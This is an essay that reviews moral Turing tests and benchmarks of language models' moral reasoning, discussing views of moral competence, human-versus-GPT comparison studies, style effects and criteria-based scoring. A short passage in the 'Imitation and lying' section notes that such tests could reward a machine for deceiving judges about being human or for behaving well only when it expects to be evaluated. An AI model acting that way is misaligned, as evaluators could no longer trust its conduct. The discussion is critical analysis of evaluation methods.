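On the mixed view, a test might at least check whether a machine has the few values that moral competence requires. How well the test can do this depends on where that minimum comes from. If it comes from the meaning of "moral", as Foot thought, any fluent speaker is qualified to apply it. A machine that preached a pointless duty to clasp one's hands would puzzle a Catholic and a utilitarian equally. This is the closest Allen and his colleagues come to what they wanted, because judges can agree without sharing an ethical theory. But the zealot meets this minimum, so a machine with his values would too.

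If the minimum consists of moral truths, such as that anyone's suffering is some reason to help them, the judges have to accept those truths themselves. The zealot's neighbours wouldn't notice anything missing from a machine that left foreigners in the snow, but judges from almost anywhere else would. Suitable judges are easier to find than on the substantive view, because people disagree less about a few basic truths than about the whole of morality.

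Asking a judge which of two respondents is less moral tests for more than a moral minimum, though. Both respondents may accept that suffering matters and still disagree about assisted dying, and the judge will then pick the one she disagrees with. It would make more sense to ask her whether either of them said anything that no decent person could accept. She could then answer "no" about both, and usually would.

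The mixed view also requires an ability to reason, and conversation is quite a good way to test for that. A judge can ask a respondent to explain in its own words why plagiarism is wrong, then ask how that explanation applies to a politician who reads out a speech her aide wrote. The man who rings his grandmother for every verdict would soon struggle if he couldn't reach her. An inability to reason is harder to detect in a language model, because a case the judge has just thought of may resemble thousands in the human writing the model was trained on.

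Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that the AI systems of the time lacked moral understanding and didn't respond to moral reasons, so they had only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. Semler also imagines an alien called TJ, who speaks English and gets on well with people but whose inner workings scientists can't explain. Would TJ's moral status change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms, or if shrunken humans were running TJ from a control room? For competence, the control room seems to matter more, because the good judgment would belong to the people inside it, as the reciter's belongs to his grandmother. If TJ kept handling new cases well, it is hard to see why a gummy-worm brain should count against TJ's judgment. A conversation can't distinguish these possibilities, since TJ would say the same things in either case.

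### Imitation and lying

Some objections to the tests depend little on which view of competence is right. Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that a moral Turing test is based on imitation, even when the judges consider actions, and that this leaves it open to deception, poor reasoning, and moral performance below what the machine is capable of.

A machine fails the original test if a judge asks whether it is a machine and it says "yes". Антипов observes that the question itself has no moral content, though the answer is honest or dishonest. The organisers could forbid the question because the conversation is supposed to be about morality. But a judge could instead ask, "Would it be wrong of you to let me think you were human?" That is a moral question, and a candid answer would probably reveal whether the judge was talking to a machine.

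Misleading a judge in a game is not much of a vice, any more than bluffing at poker is, because everyone has agreed to play. A pass wouldn't show that the machine deceives people outside the game. Building machines to pass is more worrying, because it would reward them for sounding like people with ordinary morals, which a machine with very different aims could also learn to do. This is less of a problem for the comparative test, since a machine doesn't have to seem human to pass it, but a machine that behaved well only when it expected judges to read about it would still pass.

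The original test can also reward a machine for copying a human weakness. People's answers sometimes depend on the order of the cases. A machine whose answers never did might be told apart from a person, and it would have to copy this weakness to avoid that risk. Doing so would not make it more competent on any of the three views.

Stahl argued in 2004 that computers process data without grasping what it means. He thought that grasping it takes an understanding of a whole world of meaning and practice, which in turn requires things like having a body. He therefore expected computers to have trouble with the test. If a machine without a body passed, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it understood more than Stahl thought it could, or whether talking acceptably about morality requires less understanding than he supposed.

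Gerdes and Øhrstrøm answer doubts about a machine's inner life by saying that we can observe only performance, in people as well as robots. We call a woman generous because of how she behaves, without inspecting her mind. Johansson (2010) goes further in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, arguing that because we judge whether human beings are moral agents from their behaviour and the reasons they give, we should hold a robot that passes a moral Turing test morally responsible for what it does.

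The comparison with people is only partly fair, because the same performance can be better evidence of judgment in a person than in a machine. Someone who talks sensibly about debts has usually owed or lent money, and nobody has time to memorise good answers to every question about debt, which is part of why her talk is evidence of her judgment. Sensible talk about debts is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine that engineers built to produce the sort of thing people say, just as phrasebook Hungarian is weak evidence that a tourist knows the language.

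### Talking well and behaving well

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, distinguish saying which actions are right from doing them. Someone may be very good at recognising that it is right for one person to help another, yet never help anybody. They think the original test measures only the ability to say what is right. They raise a similar objection to the comparative test, because it uses descriptions of actions rather than the actions themselves.

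The objection to the original test is correct if the test is meant to show how a machine will behave. It matters less if the test is meant to show how well the machine judges, since even the woman who doesn't report her friend's fraud could answer questions about fraud very well.

The objection is weaker against the comparative test, because the machine did the things described, and courts regularly convict people on the basis of descriptions. But a one-sentence description of someone telling a dying man's daughter the truth doesn't show whether the speaker was gentle, and a few such descriptions are little guide to what a machine will do in a quite different situation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think it will always be possible to find special cases, outside the context a system was designed for, in which it fails.

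### Inspecting the machine instead

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. They want engineers to design machines that represent their norms explicitly and reason from them transparently, so that people can predict the machines' behaviour from that reasoning. A hospital robot, for example, might have one rule against giving a second dose of a drug within six hours and another in favour of relieving pain. An inspector could look up which rule takes precedence when a patient in pain asks for an early dose, and check that the robot acts accordingly. She wouldn't have to guess this from a conversation, and whether the robot seemed human wouldn't affect the result.

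This is better than a moral Turing test for anyone deciding whether to let a robot give out drugs. But it doesn't settle the disagreement about competence, because an inspector could verify a robot that followed the zealot's rules just as thoroughly, and know exactly which families it would turn away. On the formal view, that might be most of what she needed to know. On the substantive view, she would still have to ask whether the rules were right, and if McDowell is correct, no list of rules would be right in every case.

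Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who favour explicit rules, describe another limit. The logician Arthur Prior thought that a person's present obligation would follow from a complete description of her situation and of the relevant moral rules, "if complete knowledge of these were ever attainable". Since it isn't, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect engineers to settle for robots that work within a restricted domain. The hospital robot may be dependable about doses but have no rule about what to tell the patient's daughter. A machine that has learned from examples is also much harder to verify, because there may be no list of norms for the inspector to read. She would then have to go back to testing how it behaves.

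### Whether passing is enough

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the test as a good sufficiency test for an artificial intelligence acting morally. If passing is sufficient, a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails may do so too. Failing therefore no longer counts against the machine that is wiser than its judges or the one that honours promises to the dead. The test's reliability then depends on whether a machine can pass without acting morally.

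Diane Proudfoot criticised Bohn's paper in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), which Antipov cites for the problem of false positives. A machine may pass because its programmer was especially cunning or its judge was gullible. The programmer might prepare answers to the dilemmas judges raise most often, or the judge might be impressed by any answer that mentions dignity. Longer conversations with more sceptical judges should make both less likely.

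More suspicious judges and longer questioning wouldn't help if the judges were wrong about morality. The people of Hannibal could have been extremely suspicious of talking machines, questioned one for a month, and still passed it when it defended slavery. If acting morally means doing what is really right, passing the test isn't enough to show that a machine acts morally, however clever the judges are.

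Антипов cites Bohn's short reply, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), for the claim that the test concerns artificial rather than natural morality, and explains artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable rules. If a pass shows only artificial morality, fewer passes will be false, but a pass will also tell us less. People looking for advice about a dying parent want to know whether the advice is good in the ordinary sense. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes a similar change in the meaning of "thinking", a word people now apply to devices that nobody would call insightful or wise.

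Someone can defend the test without believing that machines have an inner life. In *It's easier said than done to teach ethics and morality*, a press article from his university, the University of Agder, Bohn compares artificial consciousness to a great actor playing Hamlet, who doesn't become Hamlet. Semler also argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious. The actor comparison is useful for action too. An actor playing a generous man helps nobody by giving away stage money, but if he gives away his own money, someone is better off whatever he was feeling.

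How serious false positives are depends on what a pass means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists three interpretations of Turing's own test. On the behaviourist one, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive one, success in the game is evidence about what happens inside the machine. On the third, Proudfoot's reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing.

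That last idea has some appeal for intelligence but would be strange for moral competence. It would imply that a machine that defended slavery was morally competent in Hannibal, where the townspeople judged it competent, but not in a free state. A behaviourist account is also hard to reconcile with the substantive view unless "behaving morally" means behaving rightly, in which case judges need to know what is right. Anyone who thinks competence involves getting moral matters right should treat a pass as evidence of competence, with its strength depending on the judges and the questions.

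### What the competence question decides

The dispute about competence makes little difference to the original test. Some human beings are bad moral judges on any of the three views, so a machine could pass for human and judge as badly as they do. A machine could also be an excellent moral judge on any of the views and fail the test because it was too consistent or admitted to being a machine. The original test might still provide some evidence of whether a machine is a moral agent, which is what Allen and his colleagues proposed it for, but it is a poor test of how good an agent's judgment is.

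The choice of view matters much more to the comparative test, because it determines who should judge and what they should look for. On the substantive view, the organisers need judges with a good record on moral questions, and should worry about the mistakes those judges share. On the formal view, they need to match the machine with a human who has the same values, or at least report results separately for judges who share the machine's values and judges who don't. On the mixed view, they need judges who accept the minimum, and should ask them whether an answer falls below it.

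These are different experiments, and the same machine could do well in one and badly in the other. Organisers who recruit whoever is available and ask which answer is less moral still face the question of what competence is, because they have only measured how well a machine's answers suit a particular group of people. That may be worth knowing if the same people will use the machine, but reporting it as a measure of moral competence would be a mistake.

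## What people judged when moral Turing tests were run

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) reported what was, as far as they could tell, the first systematic trial of the moral Turing test, nearly 25 years after it was proposed. They ran versions of both the original and the comparative test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI has since replaced. They surveyed 299 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286.

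The participants read about five moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act they saw two short passages explaining why it was or wasn't wrong, one by a student and one by GPT-4. GPT-4 had only one attempt at each passage. Sixty-eight undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course had written answers, and trained raters picked the best one for each act, partly by how much they agreed with it.

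### GPT-4 against philosophy students

At first the participants didn't know that a machine had written any of the passages. They compared the passages on ten qualities, each time choosing one passage or saying they had no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs in which a participant preferred its passage minus the number in which one preferred the student's.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
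|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| By a better person | 1.08 |
| Less emotional | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Less biased | 0.21 (not significant) |
| More compassionate | −0.01 (not significant) |

Someone who preferred GPT-4's passage six times and the student's four times would give GPT-4 a lead of 2. The overall margin was modest. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but that describes how reliably people leaned towards GPT-4. The margin was widest for intelligence and rationality, which the zealot could also display.

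In the robbery pair, both passages call the act wrong. GPT-4 mentions the victim's right to safety and autonomy. The student says that the robber's intentions were bad from the start and calls the victim hard-working, which nothing in the description supports. The verdict can't explain why a participant preferred GPT-4's passage, since both passages gave the same one. GPT-4's lead was also larger on moral wrongs than on broken conventions, even though people disagree more about wearing a T-shirt to a funeral than about armed robbery. So the lead probably owed more to the reasons or the prose than to the verdicts, but the study's design doesn't separate the effects of those two.

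### How people spotted the machine

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Across the ten pairs, about 71 per cent of the guesses were right, and 80 per cent of the participants were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for a passage about starting a fire to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Only seven people had suspected that a computer was involved before the researchers mentioned it.

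Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they were better. They also mention more ordinary clues. When they asked participants what differed between the passages, 70 per cent named word choice and 70 per cent named length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

If people identified the machine by the quality of its answers, they should have done best on the moral wrongs, where its lead was largest. They did slightly worse there, with about 70 per cent of guesses right, compared with 73 per cent on the conventions. This is weak evidence against the quality explanation, though ten pairs are too few to settle the matter. The researchers also hadn't asked GPT-4 to sound like a person, so the result doesn't show how often people would have identified it if they had.

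Participants in *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used wording as a clue to whether a person or a machine had written an answer. The experiment took place in early 2024 and used two models from the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Thirty people and each model had answered 60 dilemmas with a yes or no and a written justification. New participants, paid a bonus for each correct guess, distinguished human from machine answers 64 per cent of the time when the machine was davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was the more advanced davinci-003. They tended to guess "human" when an answer was short, contained typing errors or used the first person. Many also noticed that the models often repeated the question ("it is not appropriate to...").

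### Against a professional ethicist

Undergraduates are not a demanding standard, but an earlier study had compared ChatGPT with professionals. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed each of 404 people one question from a reader, with a columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. People thought ChatGPT's advice was better.

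Danica Dillion and colleagues compared AI with a more expert human in a 2025 paper, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, an article in The Decoder, describes both of the paper's experiments from the earlier preprint. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by ordinary people. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. As in Aharoni's experiment, people could often tell which answers were the machine's.

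The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the choice of judges. He said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length, and that it would be wrongheaded to trust the average of such reactions over Appiah's judgment. This objection is serious on the substantive view, because most hurried readers may prefer the worse advice.

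One remedy would be to use expert judges. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, recruited 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, along with 69 business students and 100 people online. Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice by Appiah or GPT-4, and others saw both and picked the more useful. Experts who saw both chose GPT-4's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the people recruited online and 51.3 per cent for the business students. The experts' choices don't support Marcus's worry, but only 11 experts made them, too few to rule out a strong preference among experts for either adviser. The experts also could not check their answers against the truth, so a mistake they shared with GPT-4 would have looked like good advice.

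### How much was style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (November 2025), a reply to Aharoni's experiment in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, argues that LLMs' answers seem morally superior because of their style. If that is right, people in Aharoni's experiment mistook polished writing for moral quality. An undergraduate who quickly writes "his intentions were wrong" may be making the same point as an LLM that writes about the violation of personal autonomy, but get less credit for it.

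According to The Decoder, Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could partly but not fully explain its higher ratings.

Meincke and colleagues tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used only dilemmas that the newspaper had printed after GPT-4's release, and they point out that some of Dillion's dilemmas may have been in GPT-4o's training data. With the styles closer together, they found no reliable difference in usefulness. GPT-4's average rating was 0.11 higher on a seven-point scale, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's. This is what we would expect if style had produced most of GPT-4o's lead. But the two teams also used different models, dilemmas and questions, any of which might explain the different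 results. And when people saw both replies together, they still picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

To isolate the effect of style, Garcia and colleagues tried to change the prose of davinci-002's justifications without changing their meaning. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the justifications in plain language with occasional typing errors. With the rewritten versions, people identified whether the author was a person or a machine less than 60 per cent of the time, though still more often than chance. In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, they no longer agreed more with the machine than with people.

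The experiment doesn't quite show that the machine's advantage in those dilemmas was only a matter of polish. Taken alone, davinci-002 had no significant advantage there even before the rewriting. The clear advantage belonged to davinci-003, whose answers nobody rewrote. The rewriting also limited each justification to fewer than 120 characters, which is room for about one reason, so an answer that had weighed a son's life against his family's would have lost some of its argument along with its polish.

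### What a label does

Participants tended to disagree with answers they suspected came from a machine in all three kinds of dilemma that Garcia and colleagues used. They may have disagreed because they suspected a machine, or suspected a machine because they disliked the answer. The researchers didn't control what participants suspected, so the data fit either explanation.

In a second experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied whether people knew who had written the advice. One group saw Appiah's and GPT-4's advice with the writers' names, and another saw the same advice without them. Appiah's advice won 53.2 per cent of the choices with names and 46.3 per cent without. Because the texts were identical, the names alone raised his share by about seven percentage points, enough to change the winner. A third group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a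 human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They preferred the human 72.6 per cent of the time. This group chose whom to ask, while the others chose the more useful advice, so reading the advice may not explain all of the difference between them.

Aharoni's participants were similarly reluctant. Shortly after rating GPT-4's passages above the students', they put their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

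### Verdict or reasoning

A reader of The Ethicist who thinks a man should confess an old affair will probably prefer whichever adviser tells him to confess. In these experiments, people and machines could reach different verdicts for different reasons, so a preference for one answer could come from one or more differences between the answers.

| Experiment | Wording | Verdict | Reasons and values |
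|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Length capped for GPT-4, otherwise free | Free | Free |
| Dillion and colleagues, against Appiah | Free | Free | Free |
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 imitated Appiah | Free | Free |
| Garcia and colleagues | Rewritten in one of three sets | Free, but rated separately | Free, with justifications rated separately |

Garcia and colleagues came closest to separating the verdict from the reasoning. They asked participants whether they agreed with the yes-or-no verdict, and then with the justification. But they averaged the two replies, so an answer whose verdict participants accepted but whose justification they rejected scored a half, the same as the reverse.

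The averaging matters for their most striking result, the preference for the machine in distressing dilemmas. In those dilemmas, davinci-003 rejected sacrificing one person to save several more often than the human respondents did. If most participants rejected it too, they would have agreed with davinci-003 more often even if its arguments were no better than the respondents'. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of argument quality.

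They could partly test this with the data they have. They could separate the answers whose verdict a participant accepted from those whose verdict the participant rejected, then check within each group whether people still approved of the machine's justifications more often than the human ones. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because answers can differ in prose and values as well as in the quality of their arguments.

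### A design that would separate them

Suppose a man learns from a DNA test that his sister has a different father, and their mother begs him to keep quiet. Should he tell his sister? The researchers begin with a sound answer on each side. One is that he should, because the facts concern his sister's own body and family, and she could easily learn them from her own test and then find out he had known. The other is that he shouldn't, because the secret is their mother's, and he can press her to reveal it herself.

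They then make a damaged copy of each answer, with the same verdict, length and tone but one broken step. The damaged argument for telling might say that relatives must never keep secrets from each other, then advise him to hide the test from their mother. Anyone can see the contradiction, whatever they think about family secrets. A judge who saw both copies would only have to spot the difference, so each judge reads just one version of this dilemma and of each of several others. Before reading, she says what she would do.

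The average ratings out of ten might look like this:

| | Sound answer | Damaged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who share its verdict | 8 | 6 |
| Judges who reject its verdict | 5 | 3 |

Damaging an answer's reasoning lowers its score by two points whether or not the judge agrees with the verdict, and a verdict the judge disagrees with lowers it by three points whether or not the reasoning is sound. These judges do notice bad reasoning, but they care more about the verdict. If a machine had written the sound answer with the verdict the judges liked, and a person had written the damaged answer with the verdict they disliked, the machine would have won 8 to 3, and nobody could have told from those scores alone how much of its lead was due to reasoning.

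The effect of values has to be tested separately, because people with different values sometimes reach the same verdict. A third sound answer could also tell the man to keep quiet, but because the truth would make all three of them unhappier. If judges who care a great deal about loyalty rate this below the answer about the mother's secret, the verdict can't be the reason. One argument might still be better than the other. To check, the researchers could ask people with each set of values to mark the answer written from their own side, and keep only pairs that get similar marks. This check is imperfect, since one side may mark more generously.

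To test a machine, the researchers would have it and a person each argue for both verdicts, so that neither could win by picking the popular side. One editor would even out the prose. The researchers could also vary the tone deliberately. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, researchers scripted a chatbot to be either warm, with emojis, or formal and efficient.

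The weak point is how the answers are damaged. A contradiction or a misread fact is a flaw whatever the judge's values are, but judges may disagree about whether an omission is a flaw, as they might with the answer that left out what the lonely singer believed. The researchers would have to exclude omissions or report them separately.

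## Tests of language models that score reasons or consistency

Graders of moral reasoning have to know what matters in a case to notice when an answer leaves it out. Some researchers who test language models without comparing them to humans write down what a good answer should contain. Others ignore content and check only whether a model reaches the same verdict when the case is reworded. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* attributes the different conclusions such tests reach about models to their different definitions of moral competence.

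### Appropriate answers for relevant reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., Nature, February 2026) defines moral competence as the ability to give morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that matter morally. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

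This definition is close to the substantive view. The zealot doesn't meet it, because his verdicts on foreigners aren't appropriate, even if he derives them carefully. The man who rings his grandmother doesn't meet it either. The decent person meets it if her judgments respond to the facts that matter, since the definition doesn't require her to explain her judgments.

Haas and colleagues describe three problems in testing for this ability. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model has learned from a vast amount of moral discussion, so a good answer may only reproduce what someone else wrote. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain that the roadmap starts from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and warn that good performance doesn't establish competence in a language model. Haas and colleagues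 therefore want new cases that no model has seen, designed so that a model can't do well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. According to UAB Reporter, one of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

Another problem is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose writing cases with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. Four parts with two versions each yield 16 variants of a case, and a competent model's verdict should change only when a relevant part does. They also propose varying the format, because some models have given opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a short reply instead of offering multiple choices. Oh and Demberg (2025),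 in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

The decent person should do well on a test like this, which counts in its favour on the substantive view. But its designer has to decide which details of a case are morally relevant. The day of the week seems safe to treat as irrelevant, although someone who keeps the Sabbath may think it worse to deceive people on that day. Whether a family is foreign matters enormously to the zealot, so a designer who classes it as irrelevant has already assumed that the zealot is wrong.

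*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes relying less on such rulings by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter morally, instead of marking its answers as correct. A second language model marking the answers would need the very sensitivity that researchers are testing for. The proposed check needs no marker, but someone still has to decide which changes shouldn't matter.

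The last of the three problems is that values differ. According to UAB Reporter, morality varies across domains and cultures, and the roadmap suggests a global effort to develop culturally specific tests. Freire and colleagues describe a problem within the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one. Researchers need more than one set of acceptable answers if cultures differ, but if a model has no settled perspective, they need to find out which perspective it will answer from when somebody relies on it.

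Only some culturally specific answers are compatible with the substantive view. A test might reasonably accept different funeral customs in different towns, but not the views on slavery once held in Hannibal, Missouri.

It is also unclear how far a competent model should reflect the range of human opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas. The models' judgments matched people's when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models relied on a narrower set of values and failed to capture the variety of people's views. This need not be a fault on the substantive view, since people who contradict each other can't all be right, but it is a fault on the formal view if the model neglects the values of the person asking for advice.

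### Noticing what matters

Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five abilities:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. deciding how important each of them is;
3. saying why each of them matters;
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgment;
5. recognising what further information would help.

They think a model could predict people's verdicts without having these abilities. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

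In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered twelve cases from four earlier papers. The researchers kept only the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, once for each of the five abilities. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any ability, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

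But published cases make the moral problem easy to spot. Their writers leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" and "lie", and end by asking what someone should do. A church treasurer describing her week might say that the roof leaked, the new hymn books came, she moved £200 from the flower fund to her own account until payday, and the choir was flat again. A typical test case would begin "A treasurer steals £200 from her church", so the reader wouldn't have to pick out the theft from the other events.

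For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues made twelve new cases from unpublished everyday narratives. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant ones. They recruited professional philosophers as respondents and a new group of 586 judges. The table shows their estimates for the first ability, converted into the chance that judges would prefer a model's answer to the human one. At 50 per cent, judges would be equally likely to prefer either answer.

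| Model | Standard cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The models therefore lost the lead they had on standard cases, and three fell behind the public, though even the weakest would still win about two in five comparisons.

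The two experiments differed in their cases and human answers as well as in the buried details. Most of the judges in the first lived in North America, while most in the second lived in Britain. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new cases, which may have made them easier for it to answer. A better test would show each model the same events twice, once as a plain test case and once scattered through a long story. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the results now matter mainly as evidence about how to design a test.

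The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the public, which surprised the researchers. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or ordinary judges may be unable to recognise moral reasoning that is better than their own, in which case they might not recognise it in a model either. On average, about 73 per cent of the judges who compared the same two answers agreed on the winner. That is not far above the average of a little over 60 per cent that groups of that size would reach if everyone chose at random.

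If the zealot were asked about a family at the gate in winter, he would list their foreignness first and the cold last, if at all. He might then give his reasons clearly and combine them without error. In these experiments, the judges used their own principles to decide what counted as relevant, so most would mark him down for identifying and weighing features but could give him full marks for the rest. The five abilities therefore fit the mixed view best.

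### Experts' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) describes a test that scores answers against written criteria instead of relying on judges' impressions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

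Suppose the criteria for the meal were these:

- notices that the meal was an act of kindness (+3);
- considers whether refusing would hurt the friend (+2);
- suggests a compromise, such as eating a little (+2);
- recommends mocking the cook (−3).

The weights add up to 10, ignoring the minus sign. An answer that meets the first two criteria and doesn't recommend mockery, but suggests no compromise, does what the experts wanted on criteria worth 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points out of 10, so it scores 80. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets.

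The designers checked that the criteria didn't favour either side of a dilemma. Experts wrote good essays for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. Even these essays scored well below full marks, so a model's failure to get full marks doesn't show that it reasons worse than a philosopher.

A test can be fair to both conclusions without being neutral about values. The experts, over half of them American, decided which considerations earned points. Some criteria also penalise advice that is illegal or harmful. A model that told Huck Finn to lie to the slave hunters would have lost points for advising him to break the law.

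### Reasoning from an assigned theory

*Position* (2026) criticizes researchers for mostly checking whether models reflect human moral priorities and neglecting whether they can work out what such commitments entail in practice. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Part of *MoReBench* directly tests the ability to work out what a commitment entails, which is close to competence in the formal sense.

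The designers set aside 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories. In each dilemma the model must reason within one theory, and experts wrote the criteria solely from that theory's point of view. The theories are:

- Bentham's act utilitarianism, on which the right act produces the most pleasure and least pain;
- Kant's ethics, which concerns whether everyone could act on the principle in question;
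- Aristotle's virtue ethics;
- Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject;
- David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to.

A model assigned Bentham's theory should add up the friend's pleasure and the guest's discomfort. Saying that guests shouldn't treat a friend merely as a source of dinners would strengthen a Kantian answer, but not this one.

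The models favored some theories, notably Bentham's and Kant's, and the designers suggest that common training methods may be responsible. If competence means reasoning well from any values, this partiality is a shortcoming. But the models may just know some theories less well than others. Many more people have written about Kant than about Gauthier, and a model that knew little about Gauthier's theory could do badly on those 30 dilemmas even if it reasoned well.

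The five theories are also a narrow sample of possible values. Each has able defenders whose arguments a model may have learned in training, so a good answer might only imitate those arguments. Rules that nobody has defended in print, such as one that always puts promises to the dead above promises to the living, would be a harder test of whether a model can reason from any values.

Substantivists can also value this ability, since people often need to know what a view implies before they can tell whether it is true, but they would deny that it amounts to moral competence. A model that reasoned perfectly within all five theories would reach five different verdicts on some dilemmas, and substantivists would want to know which verdict it gave when nobody had assigned it a theory.

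### Asking models for the criteria

*MoReBench* judged leading models' moral reasoning to be both lacking and partial. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reply that its comparison of models with experts was unfair, because the experts had written lists of criteria while the models had written answers, and nobody fits every relevant point into one answer. They therefore had models write lists of criteria too.

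On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' lists of considerations covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the experts' lists. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. This suggests that the models could identify many considerations they had left out of their answers, and that a low score for an answer is poor evidence that a model is unaware of what it left out.

Four much smaller models wrote lists that captured 81 to 86 per cent of the experts' criteria, although their ordinary answers scored only 53 to 58. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge. But the lists may just be easy to write, because points like "considers the effects on everyone involved" belong on almost any list. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's list for one dilemma with the experts' list for a different one. If it still captured half of the experts' criteria,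 much of the models' success would be due to such general points.

The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts', 5,748 against 2,542 across eleven models and 100 dilemmas. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting workable steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count these as moral considerations. Most of the advantage disappears if we count only the points about consequences, duties and roles, of which the models have 1,448 and the experts 1,330.

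Zhu and Lazar then argue that many of the experts' criteria were too demanding. The instructions were to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but some criteria combined several requirements or included words like "honestly" that made them harder to meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro check its work. This changed 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

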